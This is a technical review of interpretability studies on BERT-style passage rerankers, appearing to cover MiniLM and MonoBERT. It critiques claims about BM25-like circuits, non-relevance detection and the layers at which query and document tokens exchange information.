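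Vast and colleagues suggest that depth explains the difference. Building the whole signal inside one token may take many layers, so the 12-layer models build part of it in other tokens. But MonoBERT-base doesn't fully fit this explanation, because its [CLS] vector starts to predict relevance earlier than those of the other two models. The models also differ in how they were fine-tuned.

In all three models, relevant passages were easier to separate from easy negatives than from hard ones, and accuracy rose in later layers for hard negatives than for easy ones. This fits the idea that early layers respond to shared words, since word matches alone are not enough to reject a hard negative.

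The design of the analysis may inflate the accuracy figures. The samples include only passages the model classified correctly, so the final [CLS] vectors are almost certain to separate well. The calculation also weights each sample by the model's predicted probability minus 0.5, so the direction depends partly on the output it is supposed to explain. The researchers do not mention testing on separate samples, and vectors with more dimensions make it easier to separate groups by chance. The trend across layers within one model is therefore more informative than comparing accuracy between models.

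Even a reliable rise in accuracy would not show that query tokens hold a refined signal. A linear method could separate relevant passages from random ones using only the raw exact-match information in those tokens. Information can also flow back from [CLS] to the other tokens, and what those tokens hold after the final layer does not affect the score.

### The claim that MiniLM detects non-relevance

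Vast and colleagues propose that MiniLM may detect evidence that a passage is not relevant and give a high score when it detects none, rather than detecting evidence of relevance as the MonoBERT models do.

When an ablation let [CLS] receive information only from itself, MiniLM still kept about 80% of its performance, whereas a random order would keep about a third on the same datasets. Because of the softmax leak, the remaining weight that [CLS] placed on itself still depended on the document, so Vast and colleagues asked whether that weight could control the prediction.

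In one experiment, researchers took a query and an unrelated document, blocked all attention except that from [CLS] to itself, and raised this weight from 0 to 1. In MiniLM, the predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.73 in MonoBERT-base, where the relationship was not monotonic, and 0.14 in MonoBERT-large. The researchers interpret a low weight as [CLS] collecting information from the text and a high weight as [CLS] ignoring it.

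That interpretation does not match the experiment. With all other attention blocked, [CLS] receives nothing from the text at any weight, so the curve would be the same for every query and document. One pair is therefore enough, but the curve describes how the model responds to an empty input. If MiniLM gave a high score whenever it found no sign of non-relevance, the prediction should also be high at a weight of 0, where [CLS] receives no such sign either.

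Together, the two experiments suggest a pattern that researchers could measure. If a higher self-attention weight also raises the score in ordinary ranking, MiniLM could keep 80% of its performance only if [CLS] attends more to itself when the passage is relevant. [CLS] would then collect more from the other tokens when the passage is not relevant, which would support the claim. Vast and colleagues do not report these weights for ordinary passages.

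A high default score would not settle the question anyway. One ranker could start at −4 and add 9 when it finds a match, while another starts at 5 and subtracts 9 when it finds none. For any document, the two would give the same score. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to disable the part that detects the match or its absence, which leaves the score at −4 in the first ranker and at 5 in the second.

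The closest existing test supports the view that the ranker adds points for matches. When Lu and colleagues ablated the matching heads, MiniLM's average logit on documents with an extra query term fell from about 5 to about −4. The model clearly uses evidence of a match, so the claim that it uses signals of non-relevance instead of signals of relevance is too strong. It could still use both, because heads in later layers might detect that a match is missing and lower the score.

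Some heads in MiniLM could lower the score. Heads 3.8, 9.9, 9.10 and 10.11 attend more between query and document when the passage is not relevant. Their attention patterns alone don't show whether they affect the score. If they do lower it, ablating them should raise the scores of non-relevant passages and have much less effect on relevant ones.

Models other than MiniLM may also have heads that signal non-relevance. Vast and colleagues found similar heads in MonoBERT-base (10.3 and 9.11), though only for attention from document tokens to query tokens. When they blocked [CLS] in MonoBERT-large from receiving information directly from the query or document, the model's ranking became worse than random. A worse-than-random ranking requires some remaining signal that is negatively correlated with relevance, but a leak through the softmax could also produce such a signal.

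Vast and colleagues suspect that MiniLM's pretraining by distillation is responsible, but fine-tuning also has an effect. They tested another MiniLM reranker, trained on harder negatives that ColBERTv2 had selected, and it predicted "relevant" at every self-attention weight, as one would expect from a model with a high default score. Hard negatives may encourage such a default because they often share the query's words and topic. A match is then weaker evidence of relevance, and the model can gain more by learning what makes a similar passage a wrong answer.

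## Testing whether the whole adds up to BM25

MiniLM has parts that track rarity and term counts, but it computes something like BM25 only if it multiplies the two for each query term and adds up the products. Lu and colleagues tested whether it does by fitting a linear regression that predicts MiniLM's score from the model's own rarity values and matching attention.

### The regression

For each query token *i*, the regression uses the token's rarity value, *r*ᵢ = −U₀(*q*ᵢ), taken from the top component of the embedding matrix. It also uses the matching scores, which are the total attention that the token pays to the document in each of the 13 matching heads. With *m*ᵢ as the weighted sum of these scores, the predicted relevance score is

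$$\hat{s}(q,d)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i\,r_i+b_i\,m_i+g_i\,r_i m_i\right),\qquad m_i=\sum_{k=1}^{13}\alpha_k\,\mathrm{MS}_k(q_i,d)$$

The last term in the bracket corresponds to BM25's product of rarity and term frequency. The other two let rarity and matching affect the score separately.

Lu and colleagues do not state how many coefficients they fitted. They learned the head weights, and their worked example has a separate weight for each head at each token. Each token then needs one coefficient for rarity, 13 for the matching scores and 13 for the products, which makes 27 per token, or 135 plus a constant for a five-token query. If every head had the same weight, each token would need only three, or 15 plus a constant for the query. The larger count fits better with their decision to limit queries to five tokens to keep the number of coefficients manageable.

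BM25 is a special case of this formula in which all the *a* and *b* coefficients are zero and *g* is the same for every token, since BM25 ignores the order of the query words. The regression, however, can learn a different weight for each position. In a query such as "where is wellesley", the common words come first and the rare one last. If many queries follow this pattern, a regression could give later positions more weight and approximate IDF without using the rarity values.

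A good fit therefore does not establish that MiniLM multiplies rarity by matching. Testing this would require refitting the regression without the product and measuring how much worse the fit became. Lu and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the fitted coefficients.

### How closely it follows the model's scores

They fitted the regression on 80% of their MS MARCO data and tested it on the rest. Its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.816 with the cross-encoder's scores, compared with 0.420 for BM25 with tuned constants. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the cross-encoder's scores that each accounts for linearly, 67% for the regression and 18% for BM25.

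The gap is large, but the comparison favours the regression because its coefficients were fitted to the cross-encoder's scores, while BM25 has only two adjustable constants. A fairer baseline would be a second regression with the same number of coefficients, but with ordinary word counts and IDF in place of the model's internal values. If this second regression fitted much worse, the advantage would have to come from the internal values.

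Part of the correlation may also come from differences between queries. A query's rarity values are the same for every document, so the *a* terms cannot change how its documents are ranked. They can still raise the overall correlation by predicting which queries tend to get high scores. This matters because the dataset probably contains few queries. Lu and colleagues took it from Chen and colleagues, who kept 100 queries and had retrieved 100 documents for each, which would account for all 10,000 pairs. If the 80/20 split was made by pair rather than by query, the regression was tested on queries it had been fitted on, paired with different documents.

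Lu and colleagues ran a larger test on 12 datasets from BEIR, a benchmark that covers subjects such as finance, nutrition and COVID-19 research. They took BM25's top ten documents for each query and grouped the query-document pairs by query length, from 1 to 22 tokens. They kept only the groups with more than 500 pairs. They describe 19 groups with 278,194 pairs in total, but also say that they trained 22 regressions, one for each length.

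| Median correlation with the cross-encoder's scores | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.840 | 0.762 |
| BM25 | 0.457 | 0.464 |
| Random features | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the documents. For the regression, its mean was 0.663 (standard deviation 0.314), and the median p-value was 0.072. With thousands of documents, a correlation this high would have a p-value close to zero, so Lu and colleagues probably computed it separately for each query's short list. In that case, differences between queries could not inflate it, which makes it the best evidence for the reconstruction. The reconstruction's ranking is much closer to the cross-encoder's than BM25's is, though how close varies from query to query.

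Lu and colleagues describe the results as "strong generalization to unseen datasets", but they fitted new coefficients for each query length, using 80% of the data from those datasets. The results show that this kind of formula can be fitted to MiniLM's scores in several domains, but not that one set of coefficients works across them. A stricter test would fit the formula on MS MARCO and apply it unchanged to the other datasets. Queries of different lengths could share one formula if its coefficients were the same for every position, as in BM25.

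Long queries could also have too many coefficients for the amount of training data. At 27 coefficients per token, a 22-token query needs 594, more than the roughly 400 training pairs that a group of just over 500 would provide. The average group was much larger, at about 14,600 pairs, but Lu and colleagues do not give the size of each group.

The random features show that the regression can't predict the score from just any inputs, but they are a weaker control than attention from 13 other heads would be. Many heads may attend differently to relevant and irrelevant documents, so a regression on their attention might also predict the score well. The result would be specific to the matching heads only if they predicted the score clearly better than the others.

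### What "88.4% alignment" means

Lu and colleagues also used the predicted scores to rank the documents, and measured the results with nDCG@10.

| Ranker | Mean nDCG@10 | Share of the cross-encoder's mean | Median nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.527 | 103% | 0.500 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.510 | 100% | 0.500 |
| Regression | 0.451 | 88.5% | 0.431 |
| Random features | 0.350 | 69% | 0.356 |

The paper describes the regression's result as an "88.4% alignment" with the cross-encoder, which is very close to the ratio of the two means. By the same ratio, random features reach 69%, so the regression closes only about 63% of the gap between random features and the cross-encoder.

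BM25 reaches 103%, although its scores have a correlation of only 0.457 with the cross-encoder's. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how closely one ranker matches another, because two rankers can put different documents at the top and still get the same nDCG if those documents are equally relevant.

Random features score so well because the test includes only BM25's top ten documents. If exactly one of the ten is relevant, nDCG@10 is 1/log₂(*p* + 1), where *p* is that document's position. The score is 0.289 even if that document is last, and a random order averages 0.454. The medians in the table equal the formula's values at position 3 for BM25 and the cross-encoder, position 4 for the regression and position 6 for random features. So on a typical query, the regression seems to rank the relevant document one place lower than the cross-encoder does.

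The choice of candidates also makes the test less informative about semantic matching. BM25 selected all the documents, so passages that match the query in meaning but share no words with it would rarely be included. The cross-encoder did slightly worse than BM25 here, so the test doesn't show its advantage over word counting. Reranking BM25's top thousand passages on MS MARCO, where BERT roughly doubles BM25's MRR@10, would test whether the reconstruction keeps that advantage.

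### Running the circuit on its own

The regression predicts the output of the circuit that Lu and colleagues propose without running it. It uses attention weights from the intact model, but nothing that the matching heads write into the residual stream and nothing from the two query contextualization heads or the four relevance scoring heads. The fit therefore cannot confirm Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the scoring heads perform a BM25-like sum.

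The same problem affects an argument by Vast and colleagues. They cite the correlation, which they round to 0.80, as confirmation that MiniLM passes already refined relevance signals to [CLS]. They describe the regression as combining signals that the relevance scoring heads extract and store in the query tokens. But the regression's inputs are embedding values and attention in the matching heads, so the correlation provides little evidence about what [CLS] receives or how refined it is.

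In circuit research, a proposed circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. The circuit in MiniLM has 19 of the model's 144 attention heads: 13 for matching, two for query contextualization and four for scoring. A direct test would replace the outputs of the other 125 heads with their averages and have the model rank ordinary passages. If the ranking stayed much the same, the circuit would be sufficient to produce it, at least with the feed-forward steps left in place. Repeating the test with 19 randomly chosen heads from the same layers would provide a baseline.

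Lu and colleagues did not run this test. Their ablation removed the matching heads and left the rest, which is evidence that the model needs those heads but not that the circuit is enough. The circuit may well not be enough, because they found it by adding single words to documents. Ordinary passages also require the model to work out what words mean in context, and heads outside the circuit may do that.

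Vast and colleagues came closer to such a test when they used learned masks to remove much of MiniLM's attention and found that the model still ranked well. Eight of MiniLM's ten most important heads are matching heads, and the masks kept attention between query and document in all eight. But the masks also kept connections outside the circuit, including attention within the query and within the document, so the result does not show that the circuit is sufficient.

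The largest omission from the circuit is the feed-forward steps, which Lu and colleagues left for later work. Vast and colleagues found feed-forward neurons among the most important components of all three models, though attention heads were more prominent in proportion to their number. A circuit without feed-forward steps could describe how information moves through MiniLM but miss how the model changes it.

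Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves a third of the score unexplained. They suggest that this remainder may come from nonlinear computation, from components they did not find, or from world knowledge that the model learned in pretraining. Fitting a small neural network to the same rarity values and matching scores would help separate the first explanation from the last. If the formula misses only nonlinearity, a nonlinear function of these inputs would recover the remainder, but world knowledge would require new inputs.

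### Other formulas with the same ingredients

Even a faithful circuit might not compute BM25. Lu and colleagues note that other word-matching formulas use similar signals and that MiniLM may implement one of those. They name TF-IDF, which multiplies term frequency by IDF and in its simplest form has no saturation, and query likelihood, which treats a document as a source of words and asks how probable the query would be if it came from that source. A standard version of query likelihood is

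$$\mathrm{QL}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+\mu\,p(t)}{|d|+\mu}$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the term's share of all words in the collection, and μ is a constant that keeps a missing term from giving the query a probability of zero. Each term adds log(1 + tf/(μ*p*)) to the score, aside from a length penalty and a part that is the same for every document. As in BM25, this amount is larger for rare terms and grows more slowly with each repetition.

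The two formulas differ in how rarity interacts with repetition. Suppose μ*p* is 0.01 for "wellesley" and 1 for "college", and both documents have average length. BM25 uses a *k*₁ of 1.2.

| Formula and word | One occurrence | Three occurrences | Extra credit for two repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, either word (before multiplying by IDF) | 1.00 | 1.57 | 57% |
| Query likelihood, "wellesley" | 4.62 | 5.71 | 24% |
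| Query likelihood, "college" | 0.69 | 1.39 | 100% |

Repeating a word increases its contribution to a BM25 score by the same proportion for every word, but under query likelihood the proportional increase is smaller for rare words. Researchers could look for this difference in MiniLM by using Lu and colleagues' TFC2 pairs to compare the increase in score from a word's first occurrence with the increase from the next two, separately for rare and common words. The regression as reported cannot distinguish the two formulas, because either could produce scores that correlate with its inputs.

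The model might also rely on something simpler than either formula, such as the share of query terms that appear in the document. In a study cited by Vast and colleagues, Chowdhury and colleagues probed large language models fine-tuned as rerankers and found linear traces of the number and share of query terms covered, but none of the BM25 score. Those models are much larger than MiniLM, and a model can use BM25's components without representing the final score in a form that a linear probe can find. Still, the share of query terms covered would be a useful baseline for the regression.

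### Rankers that break the axioms

Studies compared the behaviour of BERT rankers with that of BM25 before anyone had traced a circuit in a cross-encoder. In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, Câmara and Hauff (2020) expected BERT to do better than classical models on axioms about meaning. BERT broke most of the axioms yet ranked documents better than the classical models did, so they concluded that these axioms are unsuitable for analysing BERT. They left open which axioms would be suitable.

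This is awkward for the BM25 account, since BM25 follows the axioms about term frequency, term rarity and document length when other things are equal. Lu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to testing axioms one at a time, because the model combines several when it scores a document.

Their reply makes sense for pairs of ordinary documents. One document may contain a query term more often, while the other contains more words of similar meaning. A ranker that counts both could score the second document higher and appear to violate TFC1. The reply is less convincing for pairs that differ only in the property under test. If MiniLM's score were a sum of rarity times soft term frequency, adding a query term and changing nothing else should always raise the score.

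Researchers could test the reply by running the axiom tests on both MiniLM and the reconstruction, which combines several signals by a known formula. Lu and colleagues do not report doing this. If both failed on the same pairs, the combination of signals would explain MiniLM's failures. If only MiniLM failed, that would suggest the formula is missing something.

One candidate is world knowledge, which no axiom about word counts covers. Lu and colleagues mention this possibility and cite ABNIRML, a 2022 study by MacAvaney and colleagues of how neural rankers behave.

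### BERT's weaker preference for repeated terms

Padigela, Zamani and Croft (2019), in *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking*, compared the top ten passages from BM25 and the larger BERT model on 5,738 MS MARCO queries. After very common words were removed, query terms made up 20% of the words in BM25's passages and 14.7% in BERT's. The share was higher for BM25 in 96% of queries. On average, the two lists had only about three passages in common.

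For the query "what is the nationality", BM25's top result was a page listing search phrases that repeated "nationality" several times, while BERT's was a definition of the word. A ranker that used BM25's formula with the same constants and counted only exact matches would have made the same mistake as BM25.

These results don't rule out a semantic variant of BM25. Credit for similar words would favour passages with fewer exact repetitions, and a smaller *k*₁ would have a similar effect. Padigela and colleagues used a *k*₁ of 1.2, whereas the tuned BM25 that Lu and colleagues compared with MiniLM had a *k*₁ of 0.5, which lowers the value of three occurrences from 1.57 to 1.29. But BERT's choice of a definition could also reflect an understanding of what kind of answer is wanted, which no version of BM25 includes. The share of query terms in the results can't be used to distinguish between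 these explanations.

### Giving the reranker the BM25 score

If a cross-encoder already computed everything in BM25, it should gain little from being given the BM25 score. Askari, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers*, wrote the score between the query and the passage as an ordinary number. They rescaled it first, so that a BM25 score of 11 became "22", then trained cross-encoders on the extended input. On the MS MARCO development queries, all four models they tested improved:

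| Model | MRR@10 without the score | MRR@10 with the score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.342 | 0.364 |
| BERT-large | 0.360 | 0.369 |
| DistilBERT | 0.325 | 0.339 |
| MiniLM | 0.360 | 0.367 |

The improvements were statistically significant, so standard training seems to leave out some useful information that BM25 provides. MiniLM gained the least, which would fit with it already computing something close to BM25. However, Askari and colleagues trained their MiniLM reranker separately from Lu and colleagues' reranker, though from the same base model, so the two may differ internally.

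In one of their examples, the query was "what is the shingles jab?" The ordinary BERT-base ranker put a passage about roofing shingles first and the relevant passage about the vaccine 104th. BM25 ranked the vaccine passage third and the roofing passage 146th. When its input included the BM25 score, BERT ranked the vaccine passage first and the roofing passage 69th. Here word matching ranked the two passages better than the ordinary cross-encoder, which did not make full use of it.

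By contrast, adding the two scores together after ranking lowered BERT-base's MRR@10 from 0.342 to 0.290 on the development set, even with the best weights Askari and colleagues found on their validation queries. A weighted sum gives BM25 the same weight on every query, whereas a trained network can use the score for some passages and not for others. This may explain why earlier attempts to mix in the BM25 score on MS MARCO failed, even though the score contained information the reranker could use.

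Askari and colleagues also replaced every passage word that was not in the query with a mask token. On these masked passages, the ordinary BERT-base ranked less well than BM25 overall. Its MRR@10 was lower than BM25's for questions about numbers (0.177 against 0.200) but slightly higher for those asking for a description (0.224 against 0.215). Unsurprisingly, the version with the BM25 score in its input did better than both overall.

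The masked test is only moderate evidence that BERT matches words poorly. The models were never trained on passages made mostly of mask tokens, so unfamiliar input may account for some of the drop in performance. A cleaner test would add the BM25 score to Lu and colleagues' regression and measure how much the fit improves. This would show whether MiniLM's score contains exact-match information that its matching heads and rarity values do not capture.

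## The layers at which query and document exchange information

A cross-encoder can match words only if information passes between query and document tokens. The architecture allows this from layer 0, but researchers disagree about at which layer this starts in trained models, partly because they have measured different things.

### Presence, effect and need

The "first exchange" between query and document could mean the first layer in which a token from one attends to a token from the other. That is always layer 0, because the softmax gives every token a weight above zero. A useful definition based on attention alone therefore needs a threshold for how much attention counts.

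A stricter standard requires the transferred information to affect the score. Attention alone doesn't guarantee this. In a 12-layer model, a head in layer 11 may attend strongly from the query's "wellesley" to the document's "wellesley", but too late to change the score. Researchers use patching and gradient methods to look for such effects.

The strictest standard is that the exchange is necessary, so blocking it makes the ranking worse. An exchange can affect the score without being necessary. Suppose heads in layers 2 and 6 can both detect the same match, and the model adds 3 points to the score if either does. Patching the match into the layer 2 head alone raises the score by 3. But disabling that head on a matching document doesn't change the score, because the layer 6 head still detects the match.

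### Early accounts

Qiao and Liu (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, tested two versions of BERT-large. One read the query and passage jointly, and the other encoded them separately and scored the passage by the cosine similarity of the two [CLS] vectors. Both reranked BM25's top 100 passages for the MS MARCO development queries. The joint version reached an MRR@10 of 0.337, compared with 0.176 for BM25 and 0.043 for the separate version. A random order of 100 passages, one of them relevant, would average 0.029.

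Qiao and Liu concluded that BERT ranks passages well because of attention between the question and the passage. A version that encoded the two separately scored near random, which suggests that their model needed an exchange somewhere but doesn't show in which layer. The result also overstates the need for an exchange, since later bi-encoders such as TAS-B rank passages well without one. The near-random score was probably largely due to how the separate version was trained.

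They also examined attention in the joint model on 100 queries, dividing the tokens into markers ([CLS] and [SEP]), very common words and all other words. The markers received the most attention, and removing them lowered MRR by 15%. The very common words received as much attention as the other words, but removing them had no effect on MRR.

In deeper layers, attention spread over more of the sequence. But Qiao and Liu did not separate attention between the two texts from attention within each text, so their measurements cannot show at which layer the texts first exchange information. They also removed one random word from each passage, excluding common words. Most scores barely changed, but a few fell from near 1 to near 0. The most influential words were often exact matches with the query, such as "macchiato" for a question about macchiato coffee. This test does not show at which layers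 these words affect the score.

The idea of separate stages comes from Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*. They studied MonoBERT-large with attention patterns, integrated gradients and ablations that set chosen attention weights to zero. As Vast and colleagues summarise the proposal, the model works in three steps:

1. The query and the document each build up context without attending to each other.
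2. The two texts interact, and the model captures signals from that interaction.
3. The model composes these signals into a prediction of relevance.

Zhan and colleagues also found that [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation attract much of the attention in most layers but carry little information about relevance. This is another reason not to treat a large attention weight as evidence that tokens are exchanging useful information.

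In *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?* (2021), Jiang, Tang and colleagues studied a BERT-large reranker using the bottleneck method they had adapted for BERT a year earlier. They placed a bottleneck after one layer at a time and measured how much information the prediction needed from each token at that point. To check the method, they deleted the 11% of tokens it ranked highest. Across 6,980 MS MARCO queries, this lowered the predicted probability by 0.565, compared with 0.135 for deleting random tokens.

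The bottleneck identified the important words best when it was placed after layer 15 of 24 (layer 16 in the paper's numbering, which starts at 1). The share of attribution at [CLS] fell over the first seven layers, fluctuated until layer 15 and then rose to the end. Jiang and colleagues note that their deletion test never removes [CLS], which is the most important token by the last layer. The peak at layer 15 may therefore mean that the words still hold most of the useful information there, before it moves to [CLS].

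With the bottleneck after layer 15, they also compared the important tokens in 105 queries with those in the top 50 passages for each query. The overlap fell steadily from the first-ranked passage to the last, with a rank correlation of −0.98. Exact matches are therefore among the tokens that matter at layer 15. But a passage token can matter there either because an earlier layer has already matched it or because a later layer will. The experiment does not test at which layers the two texts exchange information, or in which direction.

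### Matches from layer 0 in MiniLM

Using path patching on MiniLM, Lu and colleagues found matching heads in every layer from 0 to 8, starting with head 0.8, and traced their signal to the query tokens and then to [CLS]. An exchange between query and document in layer 0 therefore affects the score, at least when someone adds a matching word to a document.

There is less specific evidence about which heads the model needs. Ablating all 13 matching heads lowered the scores sharply, but Lu and colleagues did not report ablating head 0.8 alone or only the heads in the lowest layers. The model may need the matching heads as a group but still work without the earliest ones.

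They present their circuit as reconciling two earlier views. They credit Qiao and Liu with the view that a document's vectors depend on the query, and Zhan and colleagues with the view that document tokens are largely independent of the query. In their account, query-specific signals arise in the early and middle layers, then move from the document's representations to the query's, where the upper layers combine them.

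Qiao and Liu did not measure whether document vectors depend on the query. A direct test would be to pair one document with two different queries and compare the document's vectors at each layer. The vectors will always differ somewhat because every attention weight is above zero, so the useful results would be the size of the difference and its effect on the score.

The patching results do not fill this gap. They trace matches that the heads write at the query tokens, and a head can copy information from the document's "wellesley" into the query even if that document token has received nothing useful from the query. The embeddings were also the main input to the matching heads. The simplest reading is that the match arises at the query token and that the document holds no query-specific signal before then.

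On this reading, the two views conflict less than they seem to. A model can start comparing the texts in layer 0 and still have document vectors that hardly depend on the query, as long as the useful information flows only from the document to the query.

### Twenty-five directions of attention

To study the direction of information flow as well as its timing, Vast and colleagues divide the input into five parts: [CLS], the query, the first [SEP], the document and the second [SEP]. Each part can receive information from itself or any other part, so each attention head has 25 possible directions. In *Q* ← *Q* and *D* ← *D*, tokens receive context from their own text. *Q* ← *D* carries information from the document to the query, and *D* ← *Q* carries it from the query to the document.

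They computed neuron integrated gradients for each direction and also trained masks to find which directions the model could lose. A mask has one value per direction in each head, and training adjusts these values to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}_{\mu}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\lVert\sigma(\alpha^{h,\ell})\rVert_1$$

Here **z** holds the original scores of *N* query-document pairs, and **z**_μ their scores with the masks in place. The first term penalises changes in the scores. In the second, α^{h,ℓ} holds the 25 trainable values for head *h* in layer ℓ. The sigmoid σ maps each value to a number between 0 and 1, so the sum grows with the number of open directions. The constant λ, set to 10, controls how strongly training penalises open directions.

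The researchers kept the reranker fixed and trained the masks on MS MARCO with inputs of up to 128 tokens. They then chose a cut-off for each model by hand and closed every direction below it. The averages in the table cover four TREC test sets from the training domain and six datasets from other domains.

| Model | Directions in all heads | Share kept | Average kept per head | Mean nDCG@10, intact | Mean nDCG@10, masked |
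|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 3,600 | 9% | about 2 | 0.528 | 0.513 |
| MonoBERT-base | 3,600 | 15% | about 4 | 0.525 | 0.514 |
| MonoBERT-large | 9,600 | 21% | about 5 | 0.515 | 0.504 |

Although none of the changes was statistically significant, nDCG@10 fell in 22 of the 30 comparisons and rose in only one, so the masks probably reduce ranking quality slightly. Some test sets are also small. The TREC 2019 set has 43 queries, too few to detect a slight loss reliably.

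The ranking thus holds when most attention directions are removed, and the remaining ones show where the models exchange information between the texts. Vast and colleagues use the masks and the gradients to describe a similar order of processing in all three models. In the early to middle layers, the models add context to each text's tokens from within that text while also exchanging information between the two texts. This contradicts the proposal that the models first build context within each text separately.

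Information then gathers in the query, in layers 8 and 9 of MiniLM and layers 9 and 10 of MonoBERT-base, before reaching [CLS]. The MiniLM layers fit well with the path patching results, in which heads 8.10 and 9.11 spread match information among the query tokens. MonoBERT-large seems to follow the same order, but its masks are less clear.

Vast and colleagues give more exact layer numbers in a list of the ten most important attention heads in each model, ranked by integrated gradients. For each head, they report whether the mask kept *Q* ← *D*, *D* ← *Q* or both.

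| Model | Earliest listed heads with exchange kept | Latest listed head with exchange kept |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (layers 0–11) | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| MonoBERT-base (layers 0–11) | 0.4, 0.9, 0.10 | 10.3 |
| MonoBERT-large (layers 0–23) | 1.9 | 22.4 |

Query and document could start exchanging information earlier than the list shows in MiniLM and MonoBERT-large, since the list leaves out most heads. In MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large, the exchange seems to continue through the last layer where it can still affect the score, which is layer 10 in MonoBERT-base and layer 22 in MonoBERT-large.

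The purpose of the earliest exchanges is less clear. Head 1.7 in MiniLM is a matching head, but the four early MonoBERT heads in the table did not stand out when Vast and colleagues compared attention on relevant and non-relevant passages. They may exchange information other than word matches.

In that comparison of attention patterns, heads that distinguish relevant passages occur in layers 1 to 10 of MiniLM and MonoBERT-base, but mostly in layers 9 to 23 of MonoBERT-large. These ranges show only where this attention occurs. It does not necessarily affect the score, and an exchange in layer 23 comes too late to do so.

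### What blocking attention can date

Tests of need require blocking, and the ablations that Vast and colleagues ran on BM25's top 100 passages come closest to one.

The first experiment blocked *D* ← *D* from layer 0 upwards, so that document tokens could no longer receive information from one another. Performance dropped only once the block reached about layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 9 in MonoBERT-large, and somewhat earlier in MonoBERT-base. Even with the block in every layer, all three models ranked far better than chance.

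This is some evidence against the idea that the lower layers have to encode the document before any comparison can start. If the ranking depended on that early encoding, blocking it in the first few layers should do more damage. But the higher layers can make up for the missed encoding once the block ends, so the layer at which performance drops shows only how late the model can start adding context. The intact model may start much sooner.

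Vast and colleagues offer two explanations for the ranking ability that remains under a full block. The models may not rely only on meaning in context, since they can also match isolated words. Alternatively, information from the rest of the document may still reach the model through the query tokens.

The next experiment blocked all four directions within and between the two texts: *Q* ← *Q*, *D* ← *D*, *Q* ← *D* and *D* ← *Q*. This always reduced performance more than blocking *D* ← *D* alone. Blocking all four in every layer reduced ranking performance on the TREC data to chance or below for all three models. In other domains, both MonoBERT models kept part of their performance.

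This block also prevents query tokens from exchanging information with one another, so the extra damage does not measure how much the ranking depends on exchange between query and document. For "where is wellesley", the model loses both the match with the document and the link between "where" and "wellesley". None of the experiments blocks only *Q* ← *D* and *D* ← *Q*, so none can establish the first layer in which the ranking depends on them.

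Information can also still pass through [CLS], which can collect it from both texts and return it to the query and document tokens in the next layer. Vast and colleagues suggest that the MonoBERT models detect some matches inside [CLS] this way in unfamiliar domains. A complete test of exchange would have to block these indirect routes too.

The softmax leak may also let some information about a blocked match through. Vast and colleagues consider the leak smaller in these experiments than in those where [CLS] could attend only to itself. The fall to chance on the TREC data supports their view, because a strong leak would have preserved some ranking ability. The leak could still hide a loss of ranking ability when the block covers only a few layers.

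### How the studies compare

The studies give different first layers partly because they apply different standards. The table counts layers from 0 in every model.

| Study | Model | Method | What it tests | First layer of exchange | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Liu | BERT-large | Attention weights; separate and joint encoding | Presence; need in the model as a whole | Not located | Not separated |
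| Zhan and colleagues | MonoBERT-large | Attention patterns, gradients and ablation | Presence, effect and need | After a stage of separate encoding | *Q* ← *D* |
| Jiang and colleagues | BERT-large | Bottleneck after each layer | Effect of individual tokens | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues | MiniLM | Path patching; ablation of all matching heads | Effect; need for the heads as a group | 0 | *Q* ← *D* |
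| Vast and colleagues | MiniLM | Gradients and masks | Effect | 1 or earlier | Both |
| Vast and colleagues | MonoBERT-base | Gradients and masks | Effect | 0 | Both |
| Vast and colleagues | MonoBERT-large | Gradients and masks | Effect | 1 or earlier | Both |
| Vast and colleagues | All three | Blocking from layer 0 upwards | Need | Not isolated | Not isolated |

### Which way the information flows

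The dispute over which way information flows matters for understanding the model and also for efficiency, because a search engine can compute document vectors in advance only if the query does not affect them.

Vast and colleagues describe the position of Zhan and colleagues in two ways. In their review of earlier work, they write that Zhan and colleagues stressed the transfer from document to query and questioned the reverse. In their introduction, they say their own results confirm an early transfer from query to document, and they present the equal importance of *Q* ← *D* at this stage as contrary to Zhan and colleagues. Both descriptions could be right if Zhan and colleagues thought *Q* ← *D* mattered only in later layers, but Vast and colleagues do not explain the difference.

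In MiniLM, path patching favours *Q* ← *D* because the late scoring heads collect match information from query tokens, and tracing backwards from the score leads to the heads that write to those tokens. Information sent from the query to the document can reach the scoring heads only if it enters the document by layer 8 and returns to the query by layer 9, in time for [CLS] to collect it in layer 10.

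This indirect route could be useful if the query helps the model interpret an ambiguous document word before a later head matches it. Lu and colleagues added stray words to documents, which is a poor test of this idea.

In all three models, the heads that match words do so in both directions. This may only be a by-product of nearly symmetric query-key matrices, which would give a matching pair a high attention logit in both directions even if the model uses only one.

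The masks are better evidence that *D* ← *Q* matters. Each direction has its own mask value and its own penalty, so training should close *D* ← *Q* in a head if this leaves the scores unchanged. Vast and colleagues treat both directions as important in the early to middle layers, based on the masks and the gradients. The case for *D* ← *Q* is also more plausible in the MonoBERT models, where [CLS] collects information directly from the document as well as from the query, so information that the query has added to a document token can reach [CLS] without returning to the query first.

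However, ranking might still work under a different mask that blocks *D* ← *Q*. Blocking that direction in every head at once, while leaving all others open, would test whether ranking depends on it.

### Whether the early exchange matters

There is good evidence that exchange between query and document in MiniLM's early layers affects the score. Path patching found a matching head in layer 0, and integrated gradients ranked heads 1.7, 2.1 and 3.1 among the ten most important. The two methods are unlikely to share the same error, because they work differently and one used passages with artificial additions while the other used ordinary passages.

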